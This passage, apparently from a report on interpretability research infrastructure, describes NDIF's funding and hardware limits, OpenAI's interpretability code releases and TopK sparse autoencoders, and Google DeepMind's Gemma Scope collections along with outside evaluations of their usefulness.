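One public grant pays for everything, and it ends in April 2028. NDIF may lose its hardware sooner. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail*, an entry in the catalogue of NSF-supported computers, lists Delta's GPUs as in service until 31 August 2027, eight months before the award runs out. NSF may well extend the machine's life or move NDIF to another one. If it does neither, researchers will still have the code for both the library and the server, and any institution with enough GPUs could set up its own version, though NDIF was meant to help people who don't have enough GPUs.

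Anyone can download NNsight, but NDIF's publicly funded computing is limited to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

The hosted models are also getting old. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, six months after Llama 3.1. The gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured between the models people study and the best ones available will reopen unless NDIF keeps adding new models. Each larger model takes up more of the same 1,128 GB.

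A bigger limit is that NDIF can only host models whose weights are public. This excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT-4, which are the ones most people use. NNsight's design could in principle work for them, because a researcher can experiment on a model without possessing it. Bau hoped that companies would eventually offer this kind of access, either themselves or through a neutral host. Somebody might try to steal the weights, and Bau's answer was to limit how much data users can download. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's output at one position is about 33 kilobytes. Extracting the model's 810 GB of weights in pieces of that size would take about 25 million requests, which a host should notice.

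Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also consider it technically feasible and have encouraged companies to try it. A company would still have to provide the computing power and let outsiders examine its product in detail, with little obvious commercial benefit. NDIF still gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of services where researchers can see only the inputs and outputs.

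## OpenAI's releases: small-model autoencoders and single research projects

Unlike NDIF's users, OpenAI's researchers can attach hooks to GPT-4. They have published methods and findings from that work, but almost everything outsiders can download and run is for much smaller models. The company made four main releases between 2023 and 2025. Each accompanied a research project, and work on the code mostly stopped soon after the results came out.

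### Explanations for every neuron in GPT-2

Labelling neurons by hand is slow, so in 2023 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the method. GPT-4 reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. It then tries to predict the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measures how well the predictions match the real values.

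OpenAI ran this method on all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting.

A high score could also mislead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the score depends mostly on whether an explanation covers the cases where a neuron is active, and drops little if it also covers cases where the neuron is inactive. In their example, a feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored well.

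OpenAI published the explanations and scores, a viewer, and code for producing more explanations and scores through its paid API. Some activation values in the data are slightly off because OpenAI's code computed one step of GPT-2 a little differently from the original, according to *automated-interpretability*, a page in SourcePulse's directory of open-source software. By February 2026, nobody had updated the repository for about two years.

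Groups outside OpenAI have continued the work. Neuronpedia, whose website began with these neuron data, distributes an updated package of the code, *automated-interpretability*, noting that the package has no official affiliation with OpenAI. The nonprofit EleutherAI wrote an open library for the same task and estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with an open-weight model would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

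### Twelve weeks of the Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's second release, in March 2024, was the Transformer Debugger, a web application for investigating why a small model outputs one token rather than another. It shows which neurons, attention heads and SAE latents contributed to the output, with automatic explanations of each, and lets the user intervene on them without writing code. OpenAI's demonstration videos use the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The release included the viewer, a server to run the model, a small library with hooks for GPT-2, and collections of texts that strongly activate each component.

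OpenAI created the *transformer-debugger* (2024) repository on 11 March 2024 and last changed its code on 4 June, twelve weeks later, according to the repository record. More than 4,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it by spring 2025. SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger* page still listed the project as inactive in February 2026.

The debugger came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which also produced the SAEs that followed. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company before the SAE paper appeared, and Gao and coauthors thank a colleague for supporting the work after the two men left. Their departures may help explain why nobody returned to the debugger.

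### Keeping the k largest latents

On 6 June 2024, OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2 small, along with a method for training much larger ones. The standard SAE's penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also makes the active ones too small. For example, the activation (3, 4) lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a latent of 5 would rebuild it perfectly, but with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is lowest at 4.9. The researcher also can't choose how many latents will be active, and has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error.

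Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and set the number of active latents directly:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder subtracts the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation before encoding and adds it back after decoding. In the toy example, with zero offset, the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4).

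Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the TopK rule in 2013, before anyone trained SAEs on language models. OpenAI made it work at scale. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

The rule gives every token exactly $k$ latents, though, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. At $k = 2$, the toy SAE would also keep the 4, which it doesn't need, and would return (3, 8) until training rearranged the dictionary. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

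### Reviving dead latents

Much of a large SAE's dictionary also tends to go unused. Training mainly adjusts the latents that are active, so a latent that stays out of the top $k$ for long enough may never return. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests when they did nothing to prevent it. Only 12 million latents were still alive in a 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic had trained.

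Two changes solved most of the problem. The first is in the starting values: each latent's encoder vector begins parallel to its decoder direction, so the latent responds to the same pattern that it writes. The second gives the dead latents something to do. After the active latents have rebuilt the activation, some error $e = x - \hat{x}$ remains. The dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct that error, and their attempt $\hat{e}$ enters the loss with a small weight:

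$$L_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Training can then move a dead latent towards something the active latents don't capture. This increases the computation needed by about 10%. In the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active:

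$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

An SAE that always returned the average activation would have an error of 1. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so no dictionary, however large, can remove it. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

| Latents in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
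| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A dictionary 128 times as large removes a little under a third of the error, but takes much more compute to train. The number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grows as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes roughly ten times as much compute, so the total is about 45 times as high. OpenAI did not have enough compute to finish training the 16-million-latent SAE by this standard. More capable models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error.

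Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could reconstruct every possible activation by giving each its own latent, but those latents would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether latents matched known concepts, had simple explanations, and affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too.

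### The GPT-4 autoencoder, which stayed inside OpenAI

Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. To measure how much the SAE missed, they replaced those activations with its reconstructions and ran the remaining layers of GPT-4. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

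An older measure gives the same SAE a nearly perfect score of 98.2%. It compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations, which damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. The comparison with training compute seems much more informative. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that many of the features are still hard to interpret, and estimates that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

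Outsiders can browse the GPT-4 latents in OpenAI's viewer and read the texts that activate them, but they cannot run the SAE on their own prompts because OpenAI did not release its weights. The weights alone would have been of little use, since the encoder needs GPT-4's activations as input and outsiders cannot get those. Releasing the weights would also have revealed the width of GPT-4's residual stream, and OpenAI keeps that model's architecture private.

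Researchers can download a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The README, *Sparse autoencoders*, links to the model code, the training code, the viewer and a file of links to the SAEs, all under a permissive licence. Its example loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens, although OpenAI had published its own GPT-2 library with hooks three months earlier. A short table in the example maps OpenAI's names for five places in a layer to TransformerLens addresses such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_post`. The example uses HookedTransformer, TransformerLens's older design, so it depends on volunteers to keep that design working.

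In April 2026, SourcePulse rated the *sparse_autoencoder* repository inactive, with its last code change about a year or more earlier. The GitHub account hijohnnylin, which appears to belong to Neuronpedia's Johnny Lin, has a copy of an earlier version, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, made "specifically to remove version requirements". Neuronpedia also hosts the latents.

OpenAI's TopK method has outlasted its code. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University and two other Chinese institutions, used a modified TopK design for 256 SAEs covering every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI's training library, *sparsify*, roughly follows OpenAI's recipe, and SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning* describes another independent library with both TopK and BatchTopK. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope instead used a learned threshold called JumpReLU. OpenAI therefore supplied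 a method that others could use on any open model, and those groups paid for their own computing.

### A transformer with most of its weights missing

Researchers use SAEs to interpret models that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to be easier to interpret from the start. Leo Gao led both this project and the SAE project.

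The models have a design like GPT-2's and are trained on Python code. After each step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to know what drives a neuron has to consider hundreds or thousands of connections. A neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few, which also makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

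Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

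One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
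3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

Deleting these few nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict an error. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long nested lists wrong. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a diagram, which a researcher could draw to fit behaviour that was already known.

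Some circuits are harder to isolate. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those involved in the bracket task have 1,500. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

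They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

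### What outsiders did with the sparse models

OpenAI published more of this project than of its work on GPT-4. According to the project's README, *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the release includes every model behind the paper's results, as well as the circuits, a viewer and code for running the models. The models include sparse ones with 118 million and 475 million total parameters, the bridges, and some ordinary models for comparison. The README mentions no training code and has only "[todo]" where it should point to the exact training settings. SourcePulse's *circuit_sparsity*, an undated listing, rates the repository inactive and dates the last code change to two months before the listing.

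Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a second viewer, released in February 2026. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that their usual tools gave useless labels such as "snippets of code", because the model handles only Python. They wrote a new explainer that produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable", and they labelled positive and negative activations separately because both carry meaning. The viewer covers only the MLP layers, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work has not been fully validated.

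For their website Weightpedia, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study single weights of the sparse model. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change on many pieces of code, and look for a pattern in the cases where the weight matters. They aim for a description precise enough to write as a short Python function. Researchers have since automated this kind of test and found a single short description that remains accurate on new text for 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers, and for a smaller share in ordinary transformers.

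### Later releases and gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but the first set of SAEs for them on Neuronpedia came from an independent researcher, Andy Arditi. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* introduced support for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with Arditi's BatchTopK SAEs. In late 2025 Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) listed his SAEs but none from OpenAI. Arditi and a collaborator, Chen, also reproduced OpenAI's work on a "misaligned persona" in Llama and Qwen models so that others could study it without access to OpenAI's systems.

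OpenAI may have released other interpretability or auditing tools in 2026, but there was little sign of them early in the year. On 22 March, OpenAI's public code list showed its 30 most recently updated repositories, going back to 8 February, and none was for interpretability. The closest were two collections of capability tests, frontier-evals and MLE-bench. OpenAI does sometimes return to old research code, as it did in February when it updated the repository for CLIP, an image model from 2021.

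## Gemma Scope: Google DeepMind's trained dictionaries

Google DeepMind has given outsiders much more to download than OpenAI has. On 31 July 2024, it released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, one of Google's families of open-weight models (Google DeepMind, 2024). A larger collection for Gemma 3 followed in December 2025. Between the two releases, the team behind Gemma Scope decided that SAEs were less useful than it had hoped and cut back its research on them.

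### What a full collection costs

Training a single small SAE takes little compute. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous questions about biology, trained one with 6,144 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory. But following a computation through a model requires a dictionary at every layer, and usually several at each, because nobody knows in advance which size and sparsity will work best.

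Few people outside the large companies could afford that. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that most published work before their release used small models. Studies of more modern models usually covered a single layer, and some of the most ambitious ones, such as OpenAI's, used closed models.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. With two dictionary sizes at each place, that makes

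$$(26 + 42) \times 3 \times 2 = 408$$

Gemma Scope includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of several sizes at selected layers, and it covers three layers of the Gemma 2 27B model. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Most SAEs come in several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000 downloadable sets of weights.

The size of one SAE follows from the width of the model. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), and the smallest dictionary has 16,384 latents. The encoder and the decoder each need a weight for every pair of entry and latent. Each latent also has an offset and a threshold, and the decoder has one offset per entry:

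$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 + 2 \times 16{,}384 + 2{,}304 = 75{,}532{,}544$$

The largest dictionary has 1,048,576 latents and, by the same calculation, 4.8 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion, so this SAE, which covers one point in the model, is nearly twice as large as the model.

The activations take up even more space. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma over text and saved what it computed, then trained each SAE on the activations from between 4 and 16 billion tokens. For a single place in Gemma 2 9B, the activations from 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 million gigabytes. Recomputing the activations for each SAE would have saved disk space, but the team calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more.

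Training SAEs also requires fast disks, because an SAE is so simple that the chips finish a batch almost at once and then sit idle until more data arrives. Keeping them busy takes more than a gibibyte per second for one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, so DeepMind built servers that read each activation once and passed it to several training runs. When the data arrived on time, eight of Google's AI chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,072-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

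Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6 × 10²². If each of the eight H200s in NDIF's large server sustained 400 trillion operations per second, that much computation would occupy the whole server for about seven months.

Google DeepMind reports in *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025) that for its second collection it stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained over a trillion parameters. The company believes the collection is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

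It may be possible to train SAEs like these on much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained for the study on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. In one configuration, an automated interpretability score was 0.715 after 50 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. Accuracy at classifying texts with a single latent rose only from 0.797 to 0.805. But these SAEs had around 1,300 latents active per token, more than half the number of entries in the activation, so the result may not hold for sparser SAEs. Two SAEs with similar scores can also learn different latents.

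### Thresholds and nested dictionaries

All the SAEs in both collections use an activation function called JumpReLU. Each latent has its own threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function comes from a 2019 paper on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks, and DeepMind's Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the SAE design that uses it. The loss adds a fixed charge for every active latent:

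$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, the L0 norm, is the number of latents that are not zero.

For the earlier toy activation (3, 4) and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an encoder with no offsets computes 3, 4 and 5. If the thresholds are 4.5, 4.5 and 0.45, only the third latent stays on, at its full value of 5, and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero, so with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ per active latent, the loss is 0.2. Unlike the L1 penalty, this penalty doesn't shrink the active latents.

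For a much weaker activation, (0.15, 0.2), the encoder computes 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. No latent passes its threshold, though OpenAI's TopK rule would have kept one. With every latent off, the squared error is 0.0625, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for switching one on.

However, the L0 penalty is hard to train with. Training follows slopes, but a small change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the penalty's slope is zero almost everywhere. DeepMind instead estimates a slope from the activations that fall very close to the threshold.

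For the second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) changed the penalty to the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target. If the target is 50, the penalty for 70 active latents is four times the penalty for 60. The paper also added a penalty for latents that are active on a large share of tokens, since these are often hard to interpret, and reports that this can eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

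They also adopted Matryoshka training to address feature absorption. Imagine an SAE with one latent for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on a text about dogs, but the penalty on active latents favors using only one. Training therefore adds the animal direction to the dog latent, and the animal latent stops activating on texts about dogs, so a researcher who relies on it misses all of them.

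In Matryoshka training, the SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, first with only a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary and then with larger and larger groups:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. If the smallest group contains the animal latent but not the dog latent, it can only represent a dog by using the animal latent, so the animal latent has to stay active on dogs. General concepts tend to end up at the start of the dictionary. In the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained on the 1B model, the early latents were active more often than the later ones.

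### Following a computation across layers

Gemma Scope had one suite of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope 2 has several kinds of component for tracing how a model gets from one step to the next:

| Component | Layers | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Every layer, at three places | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
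| Crosscoders | Four layers together | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together | 270M and 1B |

A skip transcoder adds a direct path from the MLP layer's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, such as rotating or rescaling its input. An ordinary transcoder has to use some of its latents to imitate this part. The skip connection's matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles it instead, which leaves the latents free for the rest. Skip connections improved reconstruction in every comparison the team made, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends them for tracing circuits.

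Crosscoders are meant for concepts that persist across layers. If Gemma detects a legal document early on, that information may stay in the residual stream for dozens of layers. Separate SAEs would each learn their own latent for it, and the researcher would have to work out that these latents represent the same concept. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for several layers. DeepMind's crosscoders cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from only one of the four and helps to reconstruct that layer and any later ones, so it can't use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

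Cross-layer transcoders do something similar for the MLP layers of the whole model, and they get very large. A latent in the first of $L$ layers needs a separate decoder vector for every layer, a latent in the second layer needs $L - 1$, and so on. With $F$ latents per layer, the number of decoder vectors is

$$F \times (L + (L-1) + \dots + 1) = F\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

which grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Separate transcoders would need only $F \times L$. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder has 351 decoder vectors for each latent per layer, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. In Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, the numbers are 1,953 and 62. The vectors are also longer in the larger model, because its residual stream is wider. DeepMind stopped at 1B.

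Even at that size, the team needed shortcuts. It spread the decoder weights over many chips and adapted code by OpenAI's Leo Gao that skips the inactive latents. It also built its multi-layer models from single-layer ones it had already trained. Joining these directly would have produced many copies of the same concept, so each time the team picked a latent from an early layer, it excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

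McDougall and colleagues then compared attribution graphs from the two kinds of transcoder. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which ends partway through an abbreviation, the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence on the answer. Anthropic had found the same. Circuit-tracer can draw attribution graphs with Gemma transcoders.

The second collection also covers chat models more thoroughly. The first had only a few SAEs for a chat model, and DeepMind trained them on ordinary documents formatted as user messages. For the second, DeepMind fine-tuned a version of every SAE on replies that Gemma 3 wrote to real users' prompts.

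### Research that used the collections

Google DeepMind reports that researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination, uncover secret information in a model, and train safer models. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, planned to move its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to examine what further training changes inside a model. Researchers also use the collections as a standard of comparison. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tests Gemma Scope's SAEs, among others, on 113 text-classification tasks.

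*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Stanford University team, is one of the largest outside studies and among the least favorable. It tested whether SAE latents are good for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations. If a latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge, adding its direction to the residual stream should make the model mention the bridge.

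They took 500 concepts at each of four places, two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's latents. For steering, they added a direction $w$ to the activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

For the SAE, $w$ was the latent's decoder direction. A much simpler method, difference-in-means, takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. Wu and colleagues gave it 72 texts of each kind per concept. They also tried asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

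GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, giving each one separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

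| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and the margin was larger on the larger model. The SAE performed worse than even a difference between two averages, which takes almost no computation.

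Wu and colleagues thought poor labels were partly to blame. Automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so a latent labelled "bridges" might respond to something narrower. They therefore used the same labelled texts given to the other methods to choose the SAE's best latent for each concept. The detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. At least for these concepts, bad labels seem to explain most of the SAE's trouble with detection but none of its trouble with steering.

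### DeepMind's own negative results

In March 2025, two months after AxBench, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own test of SAEs. They wanted a practical task on which SAEs had a good chance of succeeding, so they chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a cut-off. A probe can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would have to rely on the concepts that matter, and so would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

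They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks absent from the training data and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question in capital letters. All the activations came from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap.

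Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions evidently lacked information that a probe needed. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. With the fine-tuned SAEs, it fell by 0.039.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked only because the harmful set contained no questions. The team cleaned up the data, which improved the ordinary probes too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could also expose such flaws. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, also worked on that study.

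Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They based this on their own result, other groups' failures to use SAEs for steering, probing and removing knowledge, the known defects of SAEs, and the scarcity of convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring strange behaviour in models.

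### Objections and later results

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test measured the wrong thing. It tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. Even a perfect SAE, which split every activation into clear concepts and missed nothing, might therefore not give better probes. In his view, a fairer test would let a person look through the latents and remove the clearly irrelevant ones, which an ordinary probe doesn't allow.

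A member of DeepMind's team answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons. The size of the gap also counted against SAEs, because it meant that either harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model or the SAEs had failed to find it.

Another commenter considered the possibility that the model might have its own concept, which overlaps almost perfectly with harmful intent but differs in some cases. An SAE that found the model's concept would score worse than a probe trained on the human one, but the model's concept would better predict what the model does next. This seems to be the strongest argument for SAEs, but settling it would take a test that predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, and the probing test doesn't do that.

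AxBench has a similar limitation. Every concept in it came with a name and labelled examples, so it makes sense to use a method that learns from examples. SAEs don't need names or labelled examples, so their natural use is to find things nobody thought to look for, which is much harder to score.

DeepMind released the larger collection nine months after lowering the priority of its SAE research. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that decision and say they hope the files will still be useful to the community. They cite the quality of outside research with the first Gemma Scope and a surge of studies that trace circuits through a model. Their list of open problems favours practical uses such as debugging odd behaviour, and they are less excited about new SAE designs. In March, the team had also called Matryoshka training a hopeful sign, and it later used the method in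 the new collection.

The team's doubts were partly about whether SAEs justify their large upfront cost. Someone who downloads Gemma Scope doesn't pay that cost, so for them an SAE only has to be worth the time it takes to use.

In *Steering LLMs?*, for example, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark returned to AxBench with Gemma Scope's SAEs. They could process most of their datasets within 24 hours on one machine with H100 GPUs. They suspected that the labels were at fault, so they replaced Neuronpedia's automatic ones with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag.

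With these labels, steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA for several of the 11 subject areas tested but still fell short of prompting. With 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels instead, steering did about as poorly as in AxBench.

The two studies answer slightly different questions. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then had to steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for good matches between latents and tags and kept the best 50, after dropping rare tags and latents with little effect on the output. They therefore showed that some latents steer well and can be found, but somebody who needs to steer towards one particular concept may still find no suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

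### Licence, upkeep and Gemma 4

DeepMind's files are on Hugging Face under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Google releases the Gemma 2 models under its own separate licence.

Google paid for the computing and its staff wrote the training code, but they drew on other people's ideas, including crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic. Google's page for one set of files, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists Callum McDougall's company email address as a contact for upkeep. Trained weights need less maintenance than a library such as TransformerLens, since an SAE for Gemma 3 will work for as long as anyone uses that model. The software used with the weights does need maintenance, and much of it belongs to other groups. Google's instructions use SAELens, an independent library, to load the files, and the online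 demonstration runs on Neuronpedia. In January 2026, a few weeks after the release, Neuronpedia was still producing pages and labels for some of the models.

New models are a bigger problem, because an SAE for Gemma 3 is no use for Gemma 4. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope product page still mentioned only Gemma 3 for the second collection. *BioRefusalAudit* had found nothing from Google for Gemma 4 that spring and trained its own SAE.

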